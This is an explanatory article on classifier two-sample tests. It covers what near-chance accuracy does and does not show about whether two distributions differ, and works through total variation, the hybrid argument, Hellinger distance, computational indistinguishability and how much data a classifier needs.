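# Can a trained classifier tell training data from test data? Sample limits on distinguishing two distributions

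## What does it mean for a classifier to tell two distributions apart?

A classifier two-sample test checks whether two collections of data come from the same source. An analyst labels every item with the collection it belongs to, trains a machine-learning model, the classifier, to predict the label, and then scores the model on items it was not trained on. Classical two-sample tests work well only when each item is a single number, but the classifier version can handle photographs, text or anything else that a neural network can process. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) credits Friedman (2003) with the idea and proposes using it to judge generative models, the programs that produce artificial images and other synthetic data. The same test can compare the data a model was trained on with the data it receives in use.

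If a classifier labels 90% of fresh items correctly, the two datasets differ, and the classifier has picked up at least some of the difference. A score near 50%, which random guessing would achieve, is harder to interpret, though people tend to call such datasets indistinguishable and conclude that they come from the same distribution.

A classifier accuracy of around 50% does not prove that two distributions are the same. In *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026) first write that if accuracy stays around 50%, the real and fake images come from "exactly the same underlying distribution", but they later retract this and explain why it doesn't follow. The distinction mattered little for their results because their classifiers almost always succeeded. Even after they shrank pictures of faces from 256×256 pixels to 16×16,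 their best networks still told real from fake 74% to 92% of the time, depending on the generator.

This matters more in practice for Gassert, Magaña Hernandez and colleagues (2026), who trained a neural network to imitate a catalogue of simulated gravitational-wave detections in *Normalizing Flow Emulator for Gravitational Wave Detection Probability*. By their criterion, the imitation is "reproducing the data well" if a classifier does no better than guessing, and theirs did no better. But they also ran three other kinds of test, and they estimated that the tests would need at least 30,000 draws. They had about 47,000.

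Saying that two distributions are the same is different from saying that one reproduces the data well, and a near-chance classifier score does not support both claims equally.

### Draws, distinguishers and total variation

A distribution gives each possible item a probability. The training data comes from the source distribution, P, and the data on which somebody tests or uses the model comes from the test distribution, Q. When the question is whether fake images pass for real, P is the distribution of real images and Q is the distribution of the generator's output. A draw is one example taken at random from either distribution. A distinguisher is any procedure that takes one or more draws and outputs a guess, "P" or "Q". It could be a neural network, a lookup table or a person.

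The usual measure of a distinguisher is its advantage, a − b, where a is the probability that it outputs "Q" on draws from Q and b is the probability that it outputs "Q" on draws from P. A distinguisher that always outputs "Q" has a = b = 1, so its advantage is zero.

Accuracy follows in one line. Suppose a fair coin decides which distribution supplies the draw. Half the time it is Q, and the guess is right with probability a. The other half it is P, and the guess is right with probability 1 − b. So:

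accuracy = ½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + ½(a − b)

Now consider every possible rule for guessing, including rules that nobody could ever write down or run. The largest advantage that any of them has on a single draw is the total variation distance between P and Q, or TV for short. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap at all. Putting it into the formula gives:

best possible accuracy = ½ + ½ TV(P, Q)

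*Extreme classification* (Bleakley and Ramdas, 2026) derives the same identity. It is exact, so no rule can do better, even with full knowledge of both distributions.

Here is a small case. Suppose P and Q are both collections of animal pictures, and the only thing that varies is the animal.

| Animal | Probability under P | Probability under Q | Q minus P | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | "P" |
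| Dog | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | either |
| Bird | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 | "Q" |

The best rule outputs "Q" for birds and "P" for cats, and either output works equally well for dogs. If it outputs "P" for dogs, it is right on 80% of the draws from P and 40% of the draws from Q, an average of 60%. The advantage is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, which is also the total of the positive entries in the fourth column. That total is always the total variation distance, because the best rule outputs "Q" exactly where Q gives the higher probability.

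Suppose instead that the distinguishers can detect only whether a picture shows a dog. Dogs are equally common in both collections, so each distinguisher scores exactly 50%, however much data there is. The largest advantage within a fixed class of distinguishers is called the bounded-class distance. Here it is zero, while the total variation distance is still 0.2. Rafi and colleagues define the same quantity for a class of neural networks, and it is the closest an experiment like theirs can get to total variation.

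### How a classifier gets its score

In practice, the analyst doesn't know P and Q and has only draws from each. In Lopez-Paz and Oquab's procedure, the analyst pools the draws, labels each by its source, shuffles them, splits them into two parts, trains a classifier on one part and computes its accuracy on the other. Here n is the number of training draws from each distribution, m is the total number of held-out draws, and k is the number of draws a distinguisher receives before making a single guess. The usual test has k = 1, because the network labels held-out images one at a time, even if there are thousands of them. Raising k can make the task much easier, but a proof called the hybrid argument shows that the advantage on k draws is at most k times the best advantage on one.

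The held-out draws are needed because a large network can memorise its training draws and classify them perfectly even if the two distributions are identical. Once training ends, the network is a fixed distinguisher, and the share of held-out draws it classifies correctly estimates its accuracy, with a random error that shrinks as m grows.

*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the total variation distance between P and Q is at least twice the amount by which any fixed classifier's accuracy exceeds ½. The paper applies this bound to compressed descriptions of driving scenarios from road tests of self-driving cars. A classifier comparing different weeks in the same region reached about 53% accuracy, and one comparing different regions in the same week reached 66.5%. The distance is therefore at least about 0.07 between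 weeks and about 0.33 between regions, give or take sampling error. A better classifier could only raise these lower bounds.

### Four meanings of "indistinguishable"

At least four claims go by this word, and they run from strong to weak:

1. Identical: P = Q.
2. Close in total variation: TV(P, Q) is at most some small number.
3. Computationally indistinguishable: no distinguisher of feasible size or running time has more than a negligible advantage.
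4. No separation found: this training run, with this network and this n, produced a classifier that scored near chance on m held-out draws.

Computational indistinguishability comes from cryptography. *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration* (Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan, 2024) calls two distributions indistinguishable if no circuit of size s, meaning one made of s elementary logic operations, can tell them apart with an advantage above δ. Cryptographers usually want δ to be vanishingly small, but *Weak Zero-Knowledge and One-Way Functions* (Chatterjee, Li and Vasudevan, 2026) studies protocols in which the tolerated advantage can be a sizeable constant.

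Each claim implies the one below it. If P = Q, the total variation distance is zero. If the distance is small, no distinguisher has a large advantage, so no feasible one does. If no feasible distinguisher has a large advantage, the trained network doesn't either, because it is itself a feasible distinguisher. Its held-out score will then be near 50%, apart from random variation in the m draws.

None of these steps works in reverse.

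Two distributions can be very close in total variation without being identical, like a fair coin and one that lands heads 50.01% of the time. Such small differences are normal. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026) points out that a generative model and its target never match exactly in practice, and that with enough samples a statistical test will eventually detect the remaining difference. The claim that the two distributions are identical is therefore nearly always false before anyone trains a classifier, so it is more useful to ask how large the difference is and where it lies.

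Computationally indistinguishable distributions can also be about as far apart as two distributions get. A program that stretches a random 100-bit string into a 200-bit string can produce at most 2^100 of the 2^200 possible strings, so the total variation distance between its output and truly random 200-bit strings is almost exactly 1. If the program is a good pseudorandom generator, no feasible distinguisher can do much better than chance at telling the two apart. *Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography* includes a theorem that such pairs of distributions exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Most of cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

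The last gap, between "no separation found" and "no feasible distinguisher exists", can be shown without cryptography. Bleakley and Ramdas give a pair of distributions, P and Q. P produces 2 with probability 0.25, 5 with probability 0.15 and 7 with probability 0.60. Q produces 0 with probability 0.14, 4 with probability 0.24 and 7 with probability 0.62. A simple rule, which outputs "P" for a 2 or a 5 and "Q" for everything else, has an advantage of 0.40 and an accuracy of 70%, both the best possible.

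Suppose a learner has n = 1, a single labelled draw from each distribution, and gives each new draw the label of the nearer example, flipping a coin for ties. Its average accuracy is 49.2%, slightly worse than guessing. With plenty of labelled draws, the same nearest-neighbour method would reach almost 70%, since the values 0, 2, 4 and 5 each occur under only one label. The learner does badly at n = 1 because it has too little data, even though the distributions are easy to tell apart.

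So a near-chance score directly supports the weakest claim on the list, that this run found no separation, and every stronger claim needs its own argument. Papers often omit that argument. In a figure caption, Gassert and colleagues take their results to indicate that "it is not possible to distinguish" their generated data from the test data, but the classifier part of those results established only that one fully connected network had not done so. Diefenbacher and colleagues more carefully note that a classifier score at the level of guessing is consistent with a faithful generative model, and also with a classifier that failed to learn the relevant differences. Lopez-Paz and Oquab acknowledge in a footnote that they write "accept" the hypothesis P = Q when they mean "fail to reject" it, a shorthand that statisticians understand but other readers may well misread.

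### Why success proves more than failure

A held-out score clearly above 50% at least partly rules out three of the four claims. P and Q are not identical, the total variation distance between them has a positive lower bound, and a feasible distinguisher exists, because the trained classifier is one. This holds even if the training was sloppy or the network badly chosen.

A classifier's failure limits its own advantage, to within the uncertainty of its score, but not the advantage of any other classifier, even a very similar one. In *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, Michel and Näf (2020) built an example in twelve dimensions where 99% of Q is the same as P and the remaining 1% comes from a cluster off to one side. The total variation distance is just under 0.01, so even the best possible classifier would score only about 50.5%. They trained a random forest,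 a standard classifier made of many decision trees, on 10,000 draws from each distribution. With the usual cutoff, which labels a draw "Q" when its estimated probability of being from Q exceeds 0.5, the forest was right 49.9% of the time, and a significance test found no significant difference between the distributions (p = 0.65).

Then they moved the cutoff to 0.7. The same forest now labelled only 88 of the 20,000 draws "Q", and 75 of those 88 really were from Q. If the distributions were identical, a split that lopsided would turn up less than once in a thousand tries. Overall accuracy was still only 50.3%. (An analyst who hunts through many cutoffs has to correct for the hunting, and Michel and Näf supply a method that does.)

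When a classifier fails to tell two distributions apart, one sensible response is to try other classifiers. Rafi and colleagues train several network architectures and count a failure only when all of them fail. They also check that their networks can detect planted differences. They make copies of handwritten digit images with a very slight blur, faint noise, 64 shades of grey instead of 256, or a few corrupted pixels. A network separates the originals from each kind of copy with over 90% accuracy. They take this as some assurance that at least one of their networks will find a pattern if there is one, however subtle.

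That overinterprets the check. By the formula above, 90% accuracy means a total variation distance of at least 0.8, so the planted changes made the two distributions very different even though they were nearly invisible to the human eye. The check shows that these networks can detect faint changes that run through a whole dataset, but it is very little evidence that they can detect a difference like Michel and Näf's, which affects one draw in a hundred.

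Without assumptions about the distributions, no analysis of the same data can certify that P and Q are close. Hore and Barber (2026), in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, consider any procedure that outputs an upper limit on the total variation distance and is right at least 95% of the time, whatever P and Q are. They prove that when P and Q are continuous, the procedure must output 1, the largest possible distance, at least 95% of the time. This holds even if P and Q are identical, and for any number of draws. Lower limits don't require such assumptions. One way to get one is to pick a set of items, count how often draws from each distribution land in it, and subtract a margin for sampling error from the difference.

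An extreme case shows why. Suppose P is a continuous distribution over photographs, and Q picks at random from a fixed list of a trillion draws from P. The total variation distance between P and Q is 1, because a draw from Q is always on the list and a draw from P essentially never is. Anyone with the list could tell the two distributions apart almost perfectly. But an analyst who has only a hundred thousand draws from Q will almost certainly see no repeats. Without repeats, those draws have the same distribution as a hundred thousand fresh draws from P, so no classifier trained on them can learn to tell Q from P.

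Hore and Barber get around this problem by measuring a weaker kind of difference. They add the same kind of random noise to the draws from both distributions and measure the total variation distance between the blurred versions. They can put an upper limit on that distance without any assumptions, though the limit can become uninformative when the data has many dimensions and there are few draws. The blurred distance doesn't count differences finer than the blur.

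## If single examples cannot be told apart, can many examples together?

A distinguisher that receives k draws, all from the same distribution, can do much better than one that receives a single draw. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, one toss provides almost no evidence of the bias, but ten thousand tosses are usually enough to detect it. A short proof called the hybrid argument shows that the advantage on k draws is at most k times the best advantage on one. Marcussen and colleagues trace the argument to Goldwasser and Micali's work on encryption in the 1980s.

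### Changing one draw at a time

A distinguisher D receives a batch of k independent draws and outputs "P" or "Q" for the whole batch. We can define k + 1 kinds of batch, numbered 0 to k, where the first i draws in batch i come from Q and the rest come from P. All the draws in batch 0 then come from P, and all the draws in batch k come from Q.

Let h₀, h₁, …, hₖ be the probabilities that D outputs "Q" on each kind of batch. Its advantage is hₖ − h₀, which is the same as:

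(h₁ − h₀) + (h₂ − h₁) + … + (hₖ − hₖ₋₁)

Everything in the middle cancels, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum.

Each bracket compares two batches that differ in only one slot. Batches 4 and 5, for example, both have draws from Q in slots 1 to 4 and draws from P from slot 6 onwards, so they differ only in slot 5. So h₅ − h₄ is the advantage of a single-draw distinguisher that puts the unknown draw in slot 5, fills the other slots with draws from the right distributions, runs D, and copies its output. If no single-draw distinguisher has an advantage above δ, each bracket is at most δ, and the k brackets add up to at most kδ.

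In the earlier example of animal pictures, birds made up 20% of P and 40% of Q, and the best advantage on one picture was 0.2. With two pictures, the best rule is to output "Q" if at least one shows a bird. This rule outputs "Q" on 36% of batches with two draws from P, 52% of batches with one draw from each, and 64% of batches with two draws from Q. The two steps between these rates are 0.16 and 0.12, both below 0.2, and the total advantage is 0.28, below the limit of 0.4.

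The proof also shows that if D has advantage d on k draws, then some single-draw distinguisher has an advantage of at least d/k, because at least one of the k brackets must be that large. We don't need to know which slot that is, because picking a slot at random gives an advantage of exactly d/k on average.

The other slots still have to be filled. Someone who can produce fresh draws from P and Q can use those. Fixed items chosen in advance can also work, because the bracket is an average over all possible fillings, so at least one filling must do at least as well as the average.

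Filling the other slot with a fixed example can work better than filling it with a fresh draw. In the animal example, putting the unknown picture in slot 1 and a fresh draw from P in slot 2 gives an advantage of 0.16, because one time in five the picture in slot 2 is a bird and the rule outputs "Q" whatever the unknown picture shows. Always using a picture of a cat in slot 2 raises the advantage to 0.2, the best possible on one draw.

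Computer scientists call such built-in information "advice". A circuit can have any advice wired into it, but an ordinary algorithm can't, because it is a single program that has to work for inputs of every length.

### Why the limit is too generous

The limit kδ is easy to prove but often far too high. With δ = 0.5 and k = 3, it is 1.5, although no advantage can exceed 1. Geier (2022), in *A Tight Computational Indistinguishability Bound of Product Distributions*, uses this example to compare kδ with a better limit from probability theory, 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, which gives 0.875.

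The better limit follows from coupling. If the total variation distance between P and Q is δ, we can generate a draw from P and a draw from Q together so that the two are equal with probability 1 − δ. If we do this k times independently, all k pairs match with probability (1 − δ)ᵏ. When they all match, the distinguisher receives the same batch from either distribution, so it can gain an advantage only in the remaining cases.

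Some distributions reach this limit exactly. In one of Geier's examples, P always produces a string of zeros, while Q produces a string of ones with probability δ and a string of zeros otherwise. The best rule is to output "Q" if the batch contains a string of ones. This rule fails only when the batch comes from Q and all k draws are strings of zeros.

For other distributions, the hybrid argument's bound is far from tight. Suppose P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads with probability ½ + e. The total variation distance is e, so the hybrid argument allows for telling the coins apart after about 1/e tosses, but Marcussen and colleagues point out that it actually takes about 1/e². The expected number of heads in k tosses differs by ke between the two coins, while chance alone moves the count by about √k/2. The difference stands out only once ke is at least as large as √k, which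 happens at around k = 1/e².

Here are the best possible accuracies when the total variation distance is 0.01 in both examples:

| Draws in the batch | Limit from the hybrid argument | Rare string of ones | Biased coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 55% | 54.8% | 51.2% |
| 100 | 100% | 81.7% | 54.0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | over 99.9% | 62.4% |
| 10,000 | 100% | over 99.9% | 84.1% |

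The two problems are equally hard with a single draw, but with a hundred draws one is much harder than the other. Michel and Näf's example, where 1% of Q sits in a cluster off to one side, is much more like the rare string than the coin.

### Counting draws with the Hellinger distance

So the total variation distance on one draw doesn't determine how many draws a distinguisher needs. The Hellinger distance does, up to a constant factor. Its square is:

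d_H² = ½ Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

where the sum runs over all possible items x. Taking square roots first makes a change from 0 to 0.01 count for much more than a change from 0.50 to 0.51, which is the difference between the rare string and the coin.

Multiplying out the square gives another way to write it:

d_H² = 1 − Σ √(P(x)Q(x))

The sum in this version measures the overlap between the two distributions, from 0 when they have no items in common to 1 when they are identical. The probability of a batch of independent draws is the product of its members' probabilities, so the overlap between the distributions of batches of k draws is the single-draw overlap raised to the power k. The squared Hellinger distance between the batch distributions is therefore exactly 1 − (1 − d_H²)ᵏ.

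The last ingredient is a standard pair of inequalities: the total variation distance always lies between d_H² and √2 times d_H. Applying them to whole batches, Marcussen and colleagues get a limit on both sides:

1 − exp(−k d_H²) ≤ best advantage on k draws ≤ √(2k) · d_H

To reach an advantage of ½ (75% accuracy), a distinguisher needs at least 1/(8d_H²) draws, and about 0.7/d_H² are always enough. For the animal pictures, d_H² is about 0.030, so the number needed is between 5 and 24. For the coin, d_H² is about e²/2, and for the rare string it is about δ/2. With e = δ = 0.01, the coin takes on the order of 100 times as many draws as the string.

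### Distinguishers with limited computing power

All of these limits apply to distinguishers with unlimited computing power. What about feasible ones?

The basic hybrid argument also works for circuits, because each single-draw distinguisher in the proof is D with some inputs fixed and so is no bigger than D. The tighter limits are harder to extend to circuits, because coupling and the Hellinger distance both rely on exact probabilities that a feasible procedure may be unable to compute.

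Halevi and Rabin (2008), in *Degradation and Amplification of Computational Hardness*, took the first step, with a practical motivation. Suppose someone encrypts the same message many times and then learns that the encryption scheme is flawed, so that an eavesdropper gains some advantage ε from each ciphertext. If ε is ⅔ and there are two ciphertexts, the hybrid argument gives a limit of 4/3, which is useless because an advantage can't exceed 1. Halevi and Rabin proved that the limit 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, where t is the number of repetitions, also holds for efficient attackers, up to a negligible error. Here the limit is 8/9, so the eavesdropper still can't be certain of the message.

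The proof considers the attacker's state after the first repetition. If the attacker can reach a state from which it beats the limit for the remaining t − 1 repetitions, the argument starts again with t − 1 in place of t. If no such state is likely, estimating the attacker's chance of eventually outputting "1" right after the first repetition and comparing it with a suitable threshold gives a single-repetition attack with an advantage above ε, which contradicts the starting assumption.

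Geier found a simpler proof for non-interactive draws, with a smaller increase in circuit size. Suppose that no feasible distinguisher has an advantage above 0.5 on one draw, so the limit for two draws is 0.75, but someone claims to have a two-draw distinguisher C with an advantage of 0.8. Geier uses C to improve a guess about which distribution a single unknown draw came from. In each round, the procedure takes a second item from the currently guessed distribution and gives C both the unknown draw and the new item. C's output becomes the next guess.

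In this example the new advantage is at least 0.3 plus half the old one. Starting from a guess with no advantage at all, the rounds give 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.525. The third is above 0.5, so C can't exist. (The same thing happens for any advantage above 0.75, but it takes more rounds as the excess shrinks.)

If we know only that the single-draw advantage between P and Q is at most δ, then 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ is the best possible limit on the advantage from k draws, because the rare string reaches it. But this limit is far too high for the coin. Marcussen and colleagues wanted a limit that fits each pair of distributions, like the one the Hellinger distance gives for unlimited distinguishers.

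The ordinary Hellinger distance won't work for this. It is almost 1 between the output of the pseudorandom generator described earlier and truly random strings, even though a feasible distinguisher can barely tell them apart.

The pseudo-Hellinger distance between P and Q is the smallest Hellinger distance between two distributions P′ and Q′ such that circuits of size s can't tell P from P′, or Q from Q′, with an advantage above ε. For the pseudorandom generator, truly random strings can stand in for the output, so the pseudo-Hellinger distance between the output and truly random strings is zero.

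Call this distance δ′. The theorem of Marcussen and colleagues has two halves:

- On k draws, no circuit of size s has an advantage above √(2k) · δ′ + 2kε.
- Some larger circuit, of size roughly sk/ε⁶, has an advantage of at least 1 − exp(−kδ′²) − 2kε.

These formulas are the same as before except for the 2kε terms. So feasible distinguishers need about 1/δ′² draws, just as unlimited ones need about 1/d_H².

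The first half uses the hybrid argument again. Swapping P for P′ and Q for Q′ in all k slots changes the advantage by at most 2kε, and the ordinary Hellinger limit then applies to P′ and Q′. The second half is harder because it requires a test that works on the real P and Q. It uses multicalibration, a technique that Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced in 2018 to make predictions fair. They wanted a predictor whose probabilities are right on average within every subgroup that a simple rule can pick out.

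Marcussen and colleagues apply the multicalibration theorem to the question of whether an item drawn from an equal mixture of P and Q came from P or from Q. The theorem divides all possible items into about 1/ε cells. Within any cell that isn't very rare, no circuit of size s can pick out items that are noticeably more likely than others in the cell to have come from Q, so an item's cell contains nearly all the information such a circuit could use to tell where the item came from.

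We draw from the stand-in P′ by choosing a cell with the probability P gives it, then drawing an item from the half-and-half mixture inside that cell. We draw from Q′ the same way, but with Q's cell probabilities. Inside a cell, P′ and Q′ are identical, so only the cell a draw falls in can help tell them apart.

The best test for the stand-ins therefore computes, for each draw, how many times more likely its cell is under Q than under P. It multiplies the k ratios together and outputs "Q" if the product is above 1. This test has the same advantage on the real P and Q, because it uses only the cells, and the real distributions give every cell the same probability as the stand-ins do.

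Earlier proofs relied on Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma, which gives a set of items on which feasible circuits can't separate the two distributions. This set is enough to describe the advantage on one draw, but there may be no efficient way to recognise which items belong to it, so it doesn't lead to a good test for many draws. The multicalibration cells cover every item, and a circuit can compute which cell an item is in.

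With k = 100 and ε = 0.001, the larger circuit is about 10²⁰ times the size of the smaller one, ignoring constants, and the error term 2kε is already 0.2. Cryptographers can often accept this difference in size because they treat all polynomial sizes alike. The first half of the theorem limits what a neural network of a given size can do, but the second half doesn't guarantee that any network someone could build would reach that limit.

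### When there is nothing to put in the other slots

The other slots can be filled when efficient algorithms can sample from both distributions, or when the distinguishers are circuits, which can carry the needed examples as advice. Outside these cases, an efficient algorithm can fail completely to tell the distributions apart from one example but succeed with two.

Goldreich and Meyer (1996) give a simple proof in *Computational Indistinguishability*. In it, P produces random n-bit strings, and Q chooses from a short, fixed list of strings that no algorithm can generate. The list needs more than one string because the rule "output 'Q' if the first bit is 1" has an advantage of ½ or −½ against a single fixed string.

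A few more strings, though, are enough to fool many programs at once. For any 99 programs, there is a list of at most 100 strings, with suitable probabilities, on which each program outputs "Q" exactly as often as it does on random strings. The list can grow slowly with n, so that each program is fooled once n is large enough.

A program given two draws can check whether they match. Two strings drawn from a list of 100 match at least 1% of the time, while two random strings of any reasonable length essentially never do. The rule "output 'Q' if the strings match" therefore has an advantage of at least about 0.01, even though none of the 99 programs had any advantage on one draw.

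The hybrid argument fails at the last step in the chain of mixed batches. A match is equally unlikely with two draws from P and with one draw from Q and one from P, so the entire advantage comes from the last step, when the second draw also comes from Q. Turning that step into a single-draw distinguisher requires a string from Q in the first slot, and an algorithm without advice has no way to get one. A small circuit can have the list's most common string wired in, so it succeeds on a single draw.

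More than two draws can help further. In a later paper, also called *Computational Indistinguishability*, Goldreich and Sudan (1998) prove that for any k that grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the strings, there is a distribution that efficient algorithms can't tell from random on k draws but can on k + 1. Goldreich once thought two draws were as good as any larger number, and in the paper's acknowledgements thanks Meyer for disputing this "false belief".

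The construction uses the fact that two points determine a line, three points determine a parabola, and k + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree k. For k = 2, it uses a secret parabola over a large finite number system. Each draw from Q is a random point (x, y) on the parabola, and each draw from P is a random pair of numbers. Two points fit a huge number of parabolas, so they reveal very little. With three points, the algorithm can compute the parabola and check its value at x = 0.

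Goldreich and Sudan choose a secret parabola whose value at zero is in the first half of the number system. The algorithm outputs "Q" if it finds a value at zero in that half. It outputs "Q" nearly always on draws from Q but only half the time on random pairs, so its advantage is about ½.

The hard part is proving that k draws are not enough to tell the distributions apart. For any given test on k draws, almost every polynomial of degree k gives nearly the same result as random pairs would. One can therefore pick a single polynomial that defeats the first n programs on a list of all programs, and let n grow.

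The hierarchy disappears under either of the two conditions above. A circuit with the secret polynomial built in needs only one draw, since it can check whether the point lies on the curve. If an efficient algorithm could sample from Q, a single-draw distinguisher could use it to generate the other draws it needs.

These examples are less worrying than they may seem for somebody who trains a classifier on real data, because training data can serve as advice. An analyst who has stored one string from Goldreich and Meyer's list can check whether the next draw equals it. The examples show what a program can't do if it has never seen data from Q. Whether a classifier can learn to use its stored examples, and how many it needs, is a separate problem.

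### Tests that compare draws with each other

A batch can sometimes reveal a difference that no single example shows. The simplest case is the collision test, which looks for repeats. Suppose an image generator can make only 1,000 different pictures, all equally likely and perfectly realistic. A batch of 40 of them contains a repeat more than half the time, while a batch of 40 real photographs almost never does. Researchers have used this test to measure how varied a generator's output is.

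Livni and Mansour (2019), in *Graph-based Discriminators*, study such tests in general. They compare a test on pairs with a class of rules for single draws. They measure the capacity of the class by its VC dimension, the largest number of items that its rules can label in every possible way. The amount of data needed to find the best rule in the class grows in proportion to this number. They prove that one fixed pair test can beat every class of finite VC dimension. For any such class, there are two distributions on which the pair test has an advantage of ½, while every rule in the class has an advantage as close to zero as one likes.

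The construction needs two kinds of items, numbers and lists of numbers. The pair test checks whether one item is a list and the other is a number on that list.

For a particular list A, half of the draws from P are the list and the other half are numbers on it. Half of the draws from Q are also the list, but the other half are numbers that are not on it. Two draws from P pass the test whenever one is the list and the other is a number, which happens half the time, but two draws from Q never pass.

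A single-draw rule has to distinguish the numbers on A from those in Q without access to the list. Livni and Mansour choose A so that the rules in the class can't do this. They start with a large pool of numbers and take two random samples from it, each big enough that every rule in the class gives about the same results on the sample as on the pool. If the pool is large enough, the samples probably won't overlap. One sample becomes the list A, and the other supplies the numbers in Q.

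This doesn't contradict the hybrid argument. Fixing the list A in one slot of the pair test turns it into the single-draw rule "output 'P' if this number is on A", which has an advantage of ½. The class contains no rule close to this one, because Livni and Mansour chose A after fixing the class. The pair test doesn't need A built in, because A appears in half of the draws.

The result extends to larger batches. For every k, there is a k-draw test that can beat any class of (k − 1)-draw tests whose data requirements are finite, with an advantage above ¼.

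The infinite supply of numbers matters a lot in practice. When only N items are possible, the theorem guarantees a benefit from pairs only against classes whose VC dimension is below roughly log N. For 256×256 colour photographs, log N is about 1.6 million (in base 2), and a large modern network can have a higher VC dimension than that. So the theorem doesn't show that there is a pair test for photographs that no single-image network could match. The pair test might still be much easier to find than an equally good single-image test.

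### Classifiers that score one example at a time

The usual classifier two-sample test labels draws one by one, which loses less than one might expect if the draws are independent. Marcussen and colleagues construct a test that is close to the best that circuits of size s can do on k draws, and it also scores each draw separately and combines the scores only at the end. A network that outputs a probability q that an example came from Q can provide the same kind of score, q/(1 − q). An analyst with a batch from a single unknown source can multiply these scores without training a new network to read whole batches.

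A simple majority vote over many examples can identify their source even when a classifier does barely better than chance on single examples. Suppose a network labels single examples from either distribution correctly 51% of the time. Given 10,000 examples from the same source, a majority vote over its labels identifies that source about 98% of the time. A score near 50% on single examples is therefore weak evidence that large batches cannot be told apart.

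By the hybrid argument, if some test on batches of 100 examples has an advantage of ½, then some single-example rule has an advantage of at least 0.005. That is an accuracy of 50.25%, which is easy to miss unless the held-out set is very large. The rule may also need stored examples as advice, and ordinary training may not find it.

Combining scores helps only if the network has learned something. If it outputs 0.5 for every image, the product is 1 for any batch. This is a risk with the generator that makes 1,000 perfect pictures, because no single image looks wrong. A network that receives several images at once could learn to look for repeats. Livni and Mansour cite work by Lin and colleagues (2018), who gave the discriminator of an image generator several samples at a time during training. This significantly reduced mode collapse, in which a generator tends to produce only a few kinds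 of output.

Everything so far also assumes that the draws in a batch are independent, and real data often isn't. Suppose that P supplies frames from unrelated videos and Q supplies consecutive frames from one randomly chosen video, with each individual frame equally likely under both. Every rule for single frames then has an advantage of exactly zero, and a perfectly trained network would output 0.5 for every frame, so combining its outputs wouldn't help. Yet a person comparing two frames side by side can usually tell which source they came from. Even an imperfect network's scores can help if they vary from frame to frame, because consecutive frames tend to get similar scores and unrelated ones don't. But the analyst has to look at how much the scores vary within a batch, which there is no reason to do in a test that assumes independent draws.

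## How much data does a classifier need to learn a difference that exists?

A classifier has to learn a rule for telling P from Q from n labelled draws from each distribution. It can fail even if a perfect rule exists and the network is large enough to represent it.

### Two random piles

Suppose we randomly split N items, such as all 40-bit strings, into two piles of equal size. P is the uniform distribution over the first pile, and Q is the uniform distribution over the second. The piles have no items in common, so the total variation distance between P and Q is 1, and anyone with a list of either pile could tell which distribution each draw came from.

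A learner doesn't have the list, only n labelled draws from each distribution. From these it learns which pile each drawn item is in, but almost nothing about the other items, because the items were dealt into the piles at random.

Suppose the training draws include u different items from P's pile and v from Q's, and v is at least as large as u. A new draw from a randomly chosen source is equally likely to be any of the N items. The best strategy is to give the known answer for the u + v items already seen and to guess "P" for all the others, because P's pile has at least as many unseen items as Q's. The number of items this strategy gets right is:

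(u + v) + (N/2 − u) = N/2 + v

Dividing by N gives an accuracy of ½ + v/N. Since v can't be larger than n, no learner's expected accuracy can exceed ½ + n/N, regardless of its design or computing power.

There are about 1.1 trillion strings of 40 bits. With three million training draws from each distribution, the limit on accuracy is 50.0003%. Reaching 75% would take about 380 billion draws from each.

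Yet three million draws from each distribution are enough to show that the distributions differ. An analyst can look for items that occur in both samples, which never happens when the two sources draw from separate piles. If both sources were instead uniform on all N items, each of the nine trillion pairs of draws, one from each sample, would match with probability 1/N. There would be about eight matches on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 3,600.

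The analyst doesn't need to know N. Each sample of three million contains about eight matching pairs, so there are about 16 in total. If P and Q were the same distribution, a matching pair would be about as likely to have one member in each sample as to have both in the same sample. The chance that all 16 pairs would fall within samples is about 1 in 65,000.

Matches start to appear when n is around √N, about a million here. Learning to classify new draws takes a number of draws proportional to N.

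### Using repeats in a classifier test

An ordinary classifier two-sample test doesn't compare draws with each other, as counting matches requires, but a classifier can store its training draws and look for them among the held-out ones. In *Minimax optimal testing by classification*, Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy (2023) prove that for several families of distributions, including all distributions on a finite list of items, the number of draws classifier two-sample tests need in the worst case is close to the smallest possible for any test. For finite lists, the classifier only has to compare how often each item appeared in the two training samples.

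The choice of classifier matters a lot, though. Suppose an analyst has three million training draws and three million held-out draws from each of the two piles, P and Q. One classifier outputs "Q" for items that appear in Q's training draws and "P" for everything else. It will output "Q" for about 16 of the held-out draws from Q and none of those from P, so its accuracy is about 3,000,016 out of six million, or 50.0003%.

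The classifier has detected a real difference, even though its accuracy is close to chance. If P and Q were identical, the 16 "Q" labels would split roughly evenly between the two held-out samples, and all 16 would land on draws from Q only about once in 65,000 tries. A classifier that guessed at random on unfamiliar items would have about the same expected accuracy, but its number of correct answers would vary by about 1,200 in either direction, which would hide the 16 extra correct answers.

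Gerber and colleagues have a formula for this. Let s be the classifier's advantage, and let t be an upper limit on p(1 − p), where p is the probability that it outputs "Q". For a classifier that outputs both labels equally often, t is ¼. Ignoring constants, the number of held-out draws needed is:

(1/s) × (1 + t/s)

In this example, s is about 0.0000055. A balanced classifier with that advantage would need around 8 billion held-out draws, but the one that nearly always outputs "P" needs only a few hundred thousand.

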